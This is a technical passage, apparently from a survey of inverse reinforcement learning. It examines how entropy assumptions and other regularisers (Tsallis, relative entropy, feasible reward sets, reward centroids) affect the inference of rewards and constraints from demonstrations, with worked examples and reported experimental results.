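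The purpose of the inference also matters. Skalse and Abate point out that an observer needs the true preferences to understand the demonstrator, but not merely to imitate the demonstrator. The even split is a failure for imitation, which copying the recorded actions would avoid, but the split may be closer to the demonstrator's true preferences than the recorded behaviour is.

Adding the side as a feature can make the observer overconfident instead of underconfident. The demonstrator never passes on the right, so the size of the inferred penalty again depends on the prior or smoothing constant. Adding 1 to each count gives a penalty of log 21, or about 3.0, at α = 1. The observer infers no preference without the feature and a strong one with it, although a mild habit would explain the record equally well. Using fewer features makes the reward easier to identify, as Rolland and colleagues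 note, but it also makes such omissions more likely.

To separate habit from preference, the observer can change the environment by a known amount. Suppose each additional step lowers the reward by 1. If the demonstrator switches to the right as soon as the left route is one step longer, the preference for the left is worth less than 1. If the demonstrator still goes left when that route is five steps longer, the side probably matters and belongs among the features.

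## Inferring constraints with a maximum-entropy likelihood

Scobee and Sastry treat the absence of a high-reward trip from the demonstrations as evidence of a ban. It is evidence only if the model predicts that the demonstrator would have made the trip without the ban, and this prediction depends on the temperature α.

### How a ban raises the likelihood

Let C be a set of banned states or actions, and let Z(C) be the sum of exp(R(τ)/α) over all trajectories that avoid C. If every action has a certain outcome and none of the N demonstrations enters C, their probability is

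P(demonstrations | C) = exp(Σ R(τᵢ)/α) / Z(C)^N.

The reward is known, so C affects the likelihood only through Z(C). Each ban removes trajectories from that sum, which makes the recorded trips more probable. If the current model gives the removed trajectories a total probability of p, Z is multiplied by 1 − p, and the log-likelihood rises by −log(1 − p) per demonstration.

The best single ban is therefore the unvisited state, action or feature that appears in the largest share of the model's trajectories. Scobee and Sastry compute this share for all candidates in one forward pass through the task. Their algorithm bans the candidate with the largest share, updates the model and repeats.

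Banning something the demonstrator never did cannot lower the likelihood, so without a stopping rule the algorithm would ban everything absent from the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry stop when the next ban would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model by no more than a threshold. That reduction equals −log(1 − p), where p is the share of the current model's trips that the ban would rule out. With their usual threshold of 0.1, the algorithm bans any unvisited state that appears in more than about 9.5% of the current model's trips.

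Choosing bans one at a time is not always optimal, but after i bans the algorithm has removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i bans would remove. This bound is 75% for two bans, 70% for three and never less than 63%. The guarantee covers only the amount of probability removed, so the bans may still be false.

The method works with suboptimal demonstrations, but not with ones that violate the constraints. If one demonstration in a thousand enters a forbidden state, the algorithm cannot infer that the state is forbidden.

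Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid, where simulated demonstrators travelled from one bottom corner to the other and tried to keep the distance short. With 100 demonstrations, it found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because demonstrators heading right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. Lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations led to more false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations closely, but many of its constraints were false.

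They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot cells. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also banned three cells outside it. It left some of the obstacle's cells unbanned because its earlier bans already kept the model's trajectories away from them.

### Three permitted paths

Suppose a demonstrator can take path A, with a return of 0, or path B or C, each with a return of −1. All three are permitted, and the demonstrator takes A on all ten recorded trips.

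| | Assumed α = 1 | Assumed α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of trips on B, and on C | 21% each | 0.7% each |
| Log-likelihood gained by banning B | 2.4 | 0.07 |
| Further gain from banning C | 3.1 | 0.07 |
| Probability of ten trips on A without any ban | 0.4% | 87% |

At a temperature of α = 1, the gains per trip are 0.24 and 0.31. Both exceed the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm bans two permitted paths. At α = 0.2, the first gain is only 0.007 per trip, so the algorithm bans nothing. The first gain reaches the threshold at α of about 0.47.

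A soft-optimal demonstrator with α = 1 would produce this record only 0.4% of the time, so the observer has assumed too much randomness. But an observer who does not know that B and C are permitted cannot detect this error from the ten trips alone, because a ban on both paths predicts the record with certainty, and so does a temperature close to zero.

Scobee and Sastry leave the inverse temperature out of their formulas, reasoning that a suitable reward can absorb it. This works if the observer fits the reward to the same demonstrators' unconstrained behaviour, as Scobee and Sastry did when they learned the reward from their volunteers' walks across the empty floor before adding the obstacle. But it fails if the observer writes down a reward in arbitrary units. If B and C each take a minute longer than A, an observer who assumes α = 1 will infer that both paths are banned when measuring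 the reward in minutes, but that neither is when measuring it in seconds.

A ban that forces the demonstrator onto a worse path becomes easier to infer as the temperature falls. If all ten trips use B, banning A raises the log-likelihood by 0.86 per trip at α = 1 and by 4.3 at α = 0.2. The increase is larger at α = 0.2 because a more consistent demonstrator would have been less likely to pass up A, the better path, by chance.

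Maximum-entropy constraint inference mistakes a habit for a ban at any temperature α. Once A is banned, B and C are equally good, so the model gives each half the trips. If the demonstrator always uses B, banning C as well raises the log-likelihood by log 2, or about 0.69, per trip. Similarly, if a person always passes an obstacle on the left, the observer concludes that the right side is forbidden.

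### Poor coverage is a different problem

A permitted path can also be missing because the record is short. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal at α = 1, path B has a 9% chance of not appearing in ten trips and a 0.9% chance of not appearing in twenty. More data solves this problem, but it does not help if the demonstrator always takes A. In that case, the gain from banning B grows from 2.4 after ten trips to 24 after 100, and the false ban looks more certain.

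If demonstrators follow the model, a permitted state just common enough to pass a threshold of d is missing from all n trips with probability exp(−nd). With d = 0.1, that probability is 37% for ten trips and 0.005% for 100. This helps explain why Scobee and Sastry found fewer false constraints with more demonstrations and higher thresholds.

Assuming too low a temperature can also cause false bans, but more trips usually correct them. With an assumed α of 0.2, a single trip on B counts as strong evidence that A is forbidden. But a demonstrator whose true temperature is 1 will almost certainly use A within a few trips, and the algorithm can then no longer ban it.

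*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) reports false constraints that do seem to result from poor coverage. The method, MOCI, assumes that several groups of demonstrators have different preferences but obey the same constraints. It sorts the trajectories into groups, fits a reward for each group and then adds constraints with the greedy algorithm. In a six-by-six grid, ten trajectories came from a demonstrator who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. MOCI correctly banned the water tiles, but it also banned several ordinary tiles that neither demonstrator had visited.

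Shah and colleagues attribute the false bans to limited coverage. This is plausible because they sampled the demonstrations from soft-optimal policies, which have the kind of randomness the model assumes. They also note that banning an unvisited state raises the likelihood a lot if the state is on a good route, but only a little if it is at the edge of the map. False constraints should therefore be most common where the model predicts the most traffic.

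Over 50 repetitions with a threshold of 0.05, MOCI found 95.5% of the forbidden states. It wrongly banned only 2% of the permitted states, but because most states were permitted, about 13% of its bans were wrong. A permitted state that only just meets that threshold has a 37% chance of not appearing in 20 trips by a single group.

MOCI also learns the reward, which partly protects it against a wrong temperature. In the three-path example, a learned reward could grow until the model sent almost every trip along A, so banning B or C would add little to the likelihood. But learning the reward also means that either a penalty or a ban could again explain why a path is avoided. MOCI learned a negative weight for water in both groups as well as banning it.

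### Staying close to a boundary

Entropy also affects behaviour near a boundary that the observer already knows about. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out that a boundary limits the entropy a policy can collect by leaving it fewer safe actions. Losing one of four actions can reduce the entropy bonus by up to α(log 4 − log 3), or about 0.29α, per visit, which makes a soft-optimal policy more likely to stay away from the boundary.

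The main example is a grid with a fenced cliff in the middle of the bottom row. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the right-hand column, and in cells beside the cliff it has three available actions instead of four. As the temperature rises, the most likely path moves further from the cliff and takes longer. With no reward, an agent that starts on the left heads for the top-left corner.

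Massiani and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an agent that stays further from the boundary is less likely to cross it when something disturbs its actions. They trained a simulated pendulum to lean towards 40 degrees, with a large penalty for falling beyond 90. Higher temperatures made it stand more upright, further from its target, but also let it withstand stronger disturbances. A hopping robot became more robust too, but it moved more slowly, and at higher temperatures it sometimes learned to stand still.

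The same effect can distort the reward that an observer infers. If a policy would choose an action with probability p, forbidding that action lowers the soft value of the state by −α log(1 − p). The loss is 0.29α when p is 25%, but only 0.05α when p is 5%, as it might be for a robot with a clear destination.

If two routes are equally good but one runs beside a cliff for ten cells, the model at α = 1 favours the inland route by up to 18 to 1 when p is 25%, and by 1.7 to 1 when p is 5%. If a demonstrator is indifferent to the edge and uses both routes equally often, the observer has to add between 0.05 and 0.29 of reward for each cell beside the cliff, which makes the demonstrator seem to like being near the edge.

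The error depends partly on how the observer describes the boundary. In Massiani and colleagues' grid, an agent that moves into an outer wall stays where it is, so all four actions remain available, whereas the fence removes an action. Both descriptions could represent the same physical barrier, but only removing an action lowers the maximum entropy.

When the reward is known and the boundary must be inferred, staying close to the edge causes no such error. In a deterministic environment, a ban multiplies the probability of every permitted trajectory by the same factor, 1/(1 − p), however close it runs to the boundary. A demonstrator who walks along the edge also shows that those cells are safe, which helps locate the boundary. However, if the demonstrator keeps to one narrow line and the model predicts more wandering, unvisited permitted cells farther from the boundary can look forbidden.

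A large enough finite penalty makes violations suboptimal when there is no entropy bonus. An entropy bonus makes the policy give every action some probability, so no finite penalty reproduces a ban exactly. Massiani and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large penalty can approximate the ban as closely as desired, but they also show that any fixed penalty becomes ineffective at a high enough temperature.

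*Sampling-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Safety Constraints* (Fischer, Eyberg and colleagues) reports a similar effect in simulated traffic. A safety module removed dangerous lane changes from the available actions. Cars trained with a higher entropy weight changed lanes less often and tended to follow another vehicle in the centre lane, where more options remained open. Entropy weights from 0.01 to 1 did not reduce the reward, but a weight of 10 did. An observer who assumed a high entropy weight might therefore wrongly infer that a driver who overtakes often enjoys changing lanes.

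### Importance sampling with known constraints

Fischer and colleagues also found a problem in how some methods estimate Z. These methods sample trajectories from one policy and use importance weights to correct for the difference between that policy and the model. In guided cost learning, a trajectory's weight is its exponentiated reward divided by its probability under the sampling policy.

The demonstrator in the researchers' test was a simulated car whose reward favoured speed and penalised lane changes. They gave three methods 20,000 demonstrations of five steps each, then trained a new car on each recovered reward.

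| | Average speed (m/s) | Steps with a lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 15.29 | 5.7% |
| Maximum entropy, no importance weights | 15.34 | 5.9% |
| Relative entropy | 15.52 | 11.0% |
| Guided cost learning | 14.70 | 4.0% |

Relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning produced almost twice as many lane changes as the demonstrator made, and guided cost learning produced 30% too few. When Fischer and colleagues used the true reward and sampled from the demonstrator's own policy, the weights used in guided cost learning still raised the average share of lane changes from 6.9% to 18%. Fitting would therefore move the reward away from the true one even if it started there, so a better optimiser would not have solved the problem.

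They attribute the error to the way constraints vary with traffic. On an empty road, the car drives fast and can choose among three actions, so its rewards are high but each trajectory is improbable. For example, if all three actions are equally likely for five steps, each trajectory has a probability of 1 in 243. In a traffic jam where the only safe action is to stay in lane, the single possible trajectory has a probability of 1. Dividing by these probabilities gives a trajectory from the empty road 243 times as much weight, even before counting its higher reward. The weighted averages therefore mostly describe light traffic.

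Constraints may not be the only cause. If all trips started in the same state, ran to completion and followed the model at the right temperature, their probabilities would be exp(R)/Z and their weights would all equal Z. But the trips in this test started in different traffic and stopped after five steps. The cars also trained with an entropy weight of α = 0.1, while the importance weights used exp(R), which corresponds to α = 1. Fischer and colleagues did not repeat the comparison without constraints, so we cannot tell how much each factor contributed. Even so, the results show that an observer should compare the features of the retrained policy with the demonstrator's instead of relying on the weighted averages.

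### Learning constraints with neural networks

The greedy algorithm needs a list of candidates and a model of the environment. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network ζ(s,a), which estimates how likely an action in a given state is to be permitted. The permission score of a whole trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

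average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the current policy's trajectories.

Training raises the score where the demonstrator visits and lowers it where the policy visits. The policy then learns to maximise the known reward while avoiding low-scoring actions, and these two steps repeat. A further term rewards scores close to 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

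If the policy is more random than the demonstrator, it visits permitted places that the demonstrator does not, and the network learns to forbid them. This is another form of the three-path error. In their survey, Liu and colleagues mention the related problem that the two parts of the gradient point in opposite directions where the policy and the demonstrations overlap. This can slow training and make safe states look forbidden.

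In the main experiments, two simulated robots earned reward for covering distance. They could move backwards more easily than forwards, but a rule barred them from going more than three units back. With the method, the robots learned to obey the rule and earned about as much reward as the demonstrator. An imitation-learning baseline did equally well, while a simple classifier did much worse.

The differences were larger when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from a four-legged robot to the same robot with two disabled legs, and to a point-shaped robot that had to move in a circle. Only their own method reached the demonstrator's level. With constraints from either baseline, the robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots trained without constraints. The baselines had forbidden too much, which a count of violations alone would not have shown.

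The derivation assumes a maximum-entropy demonstrator, but Anwar and colleagues set the entropy bonus to zero in every experiment. Their results therefore support the neural-network method but do not test its entropy assumption. They also suggest that constraint inference can work well with little deliberate randomness. As α approaches zero, banning lower-reward paths than the demonstrated one adds almost nothing to the demonstration's likelihood, so the evidence for constraints comes mainly from higher-reward paths that the demonstrator avoided.

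### Constraints in random environments

When actions have uncertain results, a demonstrator may avoid a permitted action because it is risky. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 0 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, an average of −2, while a safe detour earns −1. A demonstrator who maximises average reward always takes the detour.

An observer who uses the 2008 approximation at α = 1 expects 71% of trips to use the shortcut, so banning it raises the log-likelihood by 1.24 per trip. With causal entropy, which does not treat lucky outcomes as a choice, the expected share is 27% and the gain is 0.31. That gain is still above the threshold of 0.1, but lowering α to 0.2 reduces it to 0.007. Under the 2008 approximation, lowering α instead raises the gain to 4.9.

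Constraints are also harder to interpret when transitions are random, because a careful demonstrator can enter a forbidden state by accident. Scobee and Sastry suggest treating the demonstrations as a selection of successful ones, by removing transitions into forbidden states and rescaling the remaining probabilities. The rescaled model describes the selected demonstrations, but the transition probabilities in the real environment are unchanged.

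*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) instead bases the likelihood on causal entropy. Its method computes the likelihood of a constraint and the demonstrator's tolerance for risk in the same Bellman calculation, so handling randomness does not increase the computational complexity. The method still suits only small problems because its running time grows with the cube of the number of states, according to *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023).

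Baert and colleagues extended causal entropy to continuous states and actions. Their policy maximises the known reward plus α times causal entropy while matching the demonstrator's feature expectations. The multipliers on the matching condition cannot be negative and serve as penalties on the features. A feature's penalty increases when the feature appears more often in the policy's trajectories than in the demonstrations.

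In a later version of the paper, Baert and colleagues tested the method on a grid where the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring cell instead of taking its chosen action. As these random moves became more frequent, their method earned slightly less reward and violated the constraints slightly more often, while two methods based on non-causal entropy deteriorated more. Their method also outperformed the other methods by a wide margin in a highway simulation based on recorded German traffic. Some highway trips started in violation of the constraints, so even an agent trained on the true constraints could not avoid all violations.

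Baert and colleagues also varied the entropy weight, which they call β. These are their results for two simulated robots, averaged over ten training runs:

| Entropy weight α | Half-cheetah: reward | Half-cheetah: steps in violation | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3,895 | 0% | 177 | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 4,085 | 0% | 257 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 3,499 | 0.2% | 253 | 12% |
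| 0.01 | 2,377 | 2.4% | 192 | 11% |

A weight of 0.0001 worked best for both robots. Baert and colleagues suggest that smaller weights cause overfitting to the demonstrations and that larger ones make the policy too random. The weight affects both the learned costs and the policy that has to obey them, so we cannot tell from the table whether a poor result comes from the costs or the policy. They recommend tuning the weight for each environment. This is difficult in practice because an observer who does not know the true constraints cannot count violations.

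Baert and colleagues assume the demonstrations are nearly optimal, and they acknowledge that poor ones could make the method assign high costs to permitted areas. Increasing the allowed mismatch between the features might help, but they have not tested this.

On a five-by-five grid, Shah and colleagues found that the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027 for MOCI, 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. Modelling several groups probably explains little of this advantage, since a version of MOCI with a single group also had an error of 0.027 in a separate test. MOCI also learns its reward, which the other two methods take as given, but Shah and colleagues did not measure how much this affects the error.

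### Entropy as indirect regularisation

Liu and colleagues defend the entropy assumption with bounded rationality, the idea that people settle for satisfactory decisions instead of finding the best ones. Such a demonstrator gives every permitted action some probability. They call entropy an indirect regulariser because it changes the predicted behaviour, which in turn changes the inferred constraints. A penalty on the number of bans acts on the constraints directly.

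Inferring constraints requires some allowance for mistakes, just as inferring a reward does. If the demonstrator in the three-path example takes A nine times and B once, no set of bans can make the trip on B optimal, because A is clearly permitted.

The allowance does not have to be large. At α = 1, banning C gains 0.24 per trip in this example, so the algorithm wrongly bans C. An observer who fits α to the ten trips gets 0.35. Banning C then gains only 0.07 per trip, even if the observer fits α again after the ban, so the algorithm does not ban C.

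Baert and colleagues give another reason to include entropy. Without it, a trained policy may settle on one of two routes with equal rewards. If the demonstrator uses both, the policy takes that route more often than the demonstrator does, and the method penalises it unnecessarily. An entropy bonus spreads the policy over both routes and removes the mismatch. Baert and colleagues therefore expect higher entropy weights to produce the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour.

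In the three-path example, by contrast, raising α from 0.2 to 1 adds two false bans. Entropy prevents false bans when the demonstrator spreads trips over equally good routes, but causes them when the demonstrator is more consistent than the model. A small α provides most of the benefit, because in an exact solution any positive α splits trips evenly between equally good routes. At α = 0.2, the model would still split its trips equally between two copies of A and send fewer than 1% along B.

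The constrained record alone may not be enough to choose the temperature α. If the demonstrator never takes a better route, a high α makes the omission look partly accidental, while a low α makes it look like strong evidence of a ban. The walks across the empty floor in Scobee and Sastry's experiment suggest a practical solution, which is to estimate α from a similar task without the suspected constraint. The observer can then keep that estimate fixed while looking for bans, provided that the demonstrator is equally consistent in both tasks. But a person may well pay more attention near an obstacle than in an empty room, in which case the estimate of α would be too high and some inferred bans could still be false.

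## Recovering a reward with a different regulariser or none

An observer who distrusts the entropy bonus can replace or drop it instead of tuning its weight. They can reward randomness in a different way or penalise departures from a reference policy. They can also stop modelling random choice and keep every reward under which the demonstrator did well enough.

### Tsallis entropy and sparse policies

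Two properties of the usual (Shannon) entropy cause much of the distortion described so far. Its bonus for n equal options, log n, has no upper limit, and its policies give every action some probability. Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, replace it with causal Tsallis entropy, which for a single choice with probabilities p is

W(p) = ½(1 − Σ p(a)²).

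For n equally likely actions this is ½(1 − 1/n), or 0.25 for two actions and 0.375 for four. It never reaches 0.5.

The policy follows from maximising Σ p(a)Q(s,a) + αW(p) while the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives p(a) = Q(s,a)/α − τ, where τ is the same for every action. Where that expression is negative, the best probability is zero, so

π(a|s) = max(Q(s,a)/α − τ, 0),

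and τ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the sparsemax rule. If two actions have scaled values Q/α of 0.5 and 0, then τ is −0.25 and the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If the scaled values are 1 and 0, the probabilities are 1 and 0, and widening the gap further changes nothing. A soft-optimal policy would pick the better action 62% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

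Soft-optimal and sparsemax policies differ more when there are many actions. If one action has a scaled value 3 higher than each of nine others, a soft-optimal policy picks it 69% of the time. With 99 others, it picks it only 17% of the time, while a sparsemax policy picks it every time. Lee and colleagues give this as a main reason for switching to sparsemax.

Under this rule, the gap in value between two actions that the demonstrator uses is α times the difference in their probabilities. If the demonstrator picks one action 99 times in 100 and the other once, an observer infers a gap of 0.98α, compared with 4.6α under the soft-optimal model. If the demonstrator never uses an action b, the observer can infer only that its value is at least απ(a|s) below that of any action a in use. An observer of the robot that never entered the puddle or the broken glass can therefore conclude only that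 each penalty is at least α, however often the robot passed them.

The bounded bonus also reduces the errors caused by counting options. In the earlier example of an open area with four duplicate actions, the false preference for the corridor falls from 1.39 to 0.375 per step at α = 1, and it stays below 0.5 however many duplicates are added.

Under sparsemax, a single mistake can have zero likelihood. If the demonstrator once carelessly takes an action that is worse by 5, the soft-optimal model with α = 1 gives that choice a probability of 0.7%. Sparsemax gives it zero, which rules out the true reward, so the observer has to shrink all rewards more than fivefold or raise α above 5. Sparsemax therefore loses part of the tolerance of mistakes that was the main practical argument for entropy. The weight α also still has to be chosen, because it controls how sparse the policy is, as *Sparse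 Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) showed when it introduced the regulariser.

Lee and colleagues avoid infinite penalties by matching features instead of maximising likelihood. They prove that the resulting policy minimises the worst-case Brier score, the squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Unlike log loss, the Brier score stays finite when an event given zero probability occurs.

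Lee and colleagues tested how well the learned policies imitated the demonstrator, but not whether the recovered reward was closer to the true one. In one experiment, an agent could head for any of four goals, and the demonstrations covered all four. Policies trained with Tsallis and Shannon entropy earned similar returns, but only the Tsallis version learned to reach every goal. On three of four simulated robots, the Tsallis version earned higher returns than the alternatives, and on the fourth it earned about the same as the Shannon version. Some of this advantage may be computational, because both versions used mixtures of bell-shaped distributions, for which Tsallis entropy has an exact formula and Shannon entropy has to be approximated.

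### Other convex regularisers

*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) treats Shannon and Tsallis entropy as special cases. The demonstrator maximises reward minus Ω(π(·|s)), where Ω can be any strongly convex function of the action probabilities. Every reward then has exactly one best policy, so a constant reward can no longer explain every behaviour. With Shannon or Tsallis entropy, a constant reward explains only uniformly random behaviour.

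They give an explicit reward for any such Ω. Writing Ω′(s,a) for the derivative of Ω with respect to the probability of action a, the reward is

r(s,a) = Ω′(s,a) − E[Ω′(s,a′)] + Ω(π(·|s)),

where the average is over the demonstrator's own actions a′. Under this reward, the agent's objective turns into minimising a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance from the demonstrator's policy that depends on Ω. The minimum is zero, and only the demonstrator's policy attains it.

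With Shannon entropy the formula gives α log π(a|s), the reward that merely copies behaviour. With Tsallis entropy it gives

α(π(a|s) − ½ Σ π(b|s)² − ½).

The first reward is minus infinity for an action the demonstrator never takes. The second is finite and satisfies the inequality with equality for the unused action, so it is the mildest penalty consistent with the demonstrations. Potential shaping gives other rewards, so a new regulariser does not help with that ambiguity.

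An observer who assumes the wrong regulariser misjudges the sizes of preferences even when they infer the directions correctly. Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal at α = 1 and the observer applies the sparsemax formula at the same temperature. In separate two-way choices, true gaps of 1 and 4 become 0.46 and 0.96, so a preference four times as strong looks about twice as strong. This can reverse a trade-off. A penalty of 4 is worse than two penalties of 1.5, but the observer infers 0.96 for the large penalty and 0.64 for each small one, and so prefers to incur the large one.

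Jeon and colleagues built an adversarial algorithm around their formula and tested it with five regularisers. They also compared representing the reward with an ordinary neural network and with a density-based model, which learns a policy and converts it into a reward using the formula. In a choice among four options, both worked when the demonstrator used all four. When the demonstrator used only two, the density-based model still matched the target reward, but the ordinary network got the unused options wrong because training no longer sampled them once the agent had learned to imitate. However, the target was itself computed with the formula, and other rewards fit the same behaviour. If a demonstrator picks the two options one third and two thirds of the time, the sparsemax rule at α = 1 allows any reward for the unused options that is below the best option's reward by 2/3 or more.

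A harder test is to train a new agent from scratch on the learned reward. Jeon and colleagues did this in a continuous two-dimensional world with eight directions of movement, three targets and 1,000 demonstrations. Both models had imitated the demonstrator about equally well, but the density-based reward worked better for retraining. Regulariser weights of 5 and 10 also gave better rewards than the usual weight of 1.

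Jeon and colleagues tested four simulated robots, varying a parameter q that runs from Shannon entropy (q = 1) to the quadratic Tsallis entropy (q = 2). On three robots, the trained policies reached the demonstrator's score whatever q was, but those with q = 2 usually matched its action probabilities most closely, and those with q = 1 least closely. This held even when the match was measured by the divergence that q = 1 is meant to minimise. However, new agents trained on the learned rewards did not properly approach the demonstrator's performance, which Jeon and colleagues attribute to the high variance caused by continuous probability densities. In continuous control, the evidence for these regularisers therefore comes from imitation, and their value for recovering a reward is still unproven.

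### Relative entropy to a reference policy

Another choice of Ω is α times the KL divergence from the demonstrator's policy to a reference policy π₀. Snoswell and colleagues used a reference for whole trajectories, whereas this one applies to each action. Putting it into Jeon and colleagues' formula gives

r(s,a) = α log [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)].

The reward now measures departures from the reference. Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 90% of trips before a toll and on 50% afterwards. With α = 1 and a uniform reference, the reward inferred from the later trips shows no preference between the roads. If the reference is instead the driver's earlier behaviour, the same trips imply a toll penalty of log 9, or about 2.2. A habit that affects both periods equally cancels out, which cannot happen with ordinary entropy regularisation.

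The same calculation can give a badly wrong answer if the reference is unsuitable. If the reference is a group of other drivers who take the motorway on 99% of trips, a driver who takes it on 90% appears to dislike it by 2.4. That may fairly describe how this driver differs from the group, but it is the reverse of the driver's own preference. If the reference never takes some action that the demonstrator takes, no finite reward explains the record. Relative entropy is therefore most useful when the observer has a record of the same demonstrator in a situation that differs only in what the observer wants to measure.

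### Keeping every reward that fits

Each of these regularisers ties the frequency of an action to its value. An observer who does not believe in any such link can ask only which rewards make the observed behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell wrote this condition as linear inequalities, which lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give in the form

(P_a − P_π)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≤ 0 for every action a.

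Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the transition probabilities under action a, and P_π holds those under the demonstrator's policy. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state when the demonstrator acts, so the inequality means that no other action leads to better states on average. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the condition in terms of an action's advantage, which is the gain from taking that action once instead of following the policy. Actions the demonstrator takes must have an advantage of zero, and the others at most zero. If the other actions all have negative advantages, the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one.

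The rewards that satisfy these conditions form the feasible reward set. According to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), Ng and Russell left this set implicit, and work in 2021 defined it explicitly. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) treat the whole set as the answer and leave the choice of one reward for later.

The feasible set depends on which actions appear in the record, not on how often they appear. It is the same whether a demonstrator takes an action 1% or 50% of the time. There is no temperature, so a wrong temperature can't cause errors. But, as with any model that assumes strict optimality, an action taken once by mistake is still treated as optimal.

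Metelli and colleagues prove that the set responds gently to errors in the transition probabilities: nearly correct probabilities give a nearly correct set. They also determined how many observations of the environment this takes when the observer can sample any state and action at will. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, the number grows as

(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S),

up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the tolerated error and δ the probability of exceeding it. With a fixed record, the observer may never see what some actions lead to. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes an answer to this problem, which is to learn two sets, one that lies inside the feasible set and one that contains it.

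### Margins and averages

A feasible set always contains useless rewards. In a task that never ends, for example, a constant reward c gives every policy the same discounted total, c/(1 − γ), so it fits any behaviour. Without a regulariser to exclude such rewards, the observer needs another rule to do so.

The oldest rule requires the demonstrator's actions to beat the alternatives by a minimum margin. Metelli and colleagues show that a small estimation error can then sharply change the set of allowed rewards. In their example, the demonstrator's action leads to a good state with a probability slightly above one half, but the observer estimates it as slightly below. In a long enough task, the true reward satisfies a margin that no reward can satisfy under the estimate. Allowing only rewards that depend solely on the state causes a similar problem. The error reverses which of two states must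 be at least as good, so the true and estimated sets differ by at least 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, however small the error.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prefer to average over the set, because picking an arbitrary member is risky, and guarding against the worst member can be too cautious and is hard to compute. An average needs a prior, and they prove that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies, because those policies are optimal under more of these rewards than others. For example, suppose going left leads to a room with one available action, and going right leads to a room with ten. The best of ten random rewards averages 0.82 and a single one averages 0, so most random rewards favour going right, and the prior creates a preference for more options even without an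 entropy bonus.

Their remedy is to bound the values and advantages instead of the rewards, which gives every policy the same weight. The average reward, or centroid, then has a simple formula for each behavioural model:

| Assumed demonstrator | Centroid, after rescaling |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the action taken, 0 for the others |
| Soft-optimal | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log of π(a\|s) divided by the highest action probability in s |

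If the demonstrator is optimal, the observer only has to see each visited state once. If there are 20 such states and the rarest appears in 10% of trajectories, Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee requires 60 trajectories for a 95% chance of recovering the centroid exactly.

The soft-optimal centroid is again the reward that copies behaviour. Averaging cancels the unknown state values because positive and negative values are equally represented. Lazzati and Metelli saw the expected copying in simulations on a ten-by-ten grid where the new environment reversed the direction of every arrow. In the cells the demonstrator had visited, agents trained on the centroids tried to replay the demonstrator's actions, even though those actions now led in the opposite direction.

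Lazzati and Metelli plan with the centroid but without an entropy bonus, which has a further side effect. With log π as the reward, an agent loses 0.69 per step where the demonstrator split evenly between two actions, and nothing where the demonstrator always chose the same action. In a new environment, it will therefore seek out places where the demonstrator was predictable. The Boltzmann-rational centroid does not have this problem, because its best action always earns zero. Either centroid is a defensible guess for an observer with no other information, but it adds no information about what the demonstrator wanted.

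### Declaring how suboptimal each demonstrator is

The plain feasible set excludes every reward under which the demonstrator loses anything, without distinguishing a loss of 0.001 from a total loss. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this by letting the observer specify how much each demonstrator may lose.

They describe demonstrator k by an occupancy measure d_k, the discounted share of time spent on each state-action pair, and a declared bound ε_k. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, because a bound on losses means nothing until the reward has a scale. A reward is feasible if no demonstrator loses more than their bound:

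max r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every k,

where the maximum is over all possible occupancy measures d. This is equivalent to a linear programme. The observer looks for a reward r and state values v such that v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] everywhere and each demonstrator's return falls short of the average starting value, times 1 − γ, by at most ε_k. The feasible set for several demonstrators is the intersection of their individual sets, so it can only shrink as the observer adds more.

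For example, suppose a demonstrator chooses between two actions and picks the first, which is truly better, 90% of the time. Let Δ be the first action's reward minus the second's. The demonstrator loses 0.1Δ on average if Δ is positive and 0.9|Δ| if it is negative. If the declared bound on this loss is 0.1, Δ can be anywhere from −0.11 to 1. The observer therefore knows that the second action is better by at most 0.11, without assuming anything about why the demonstrator sometimes takes it.

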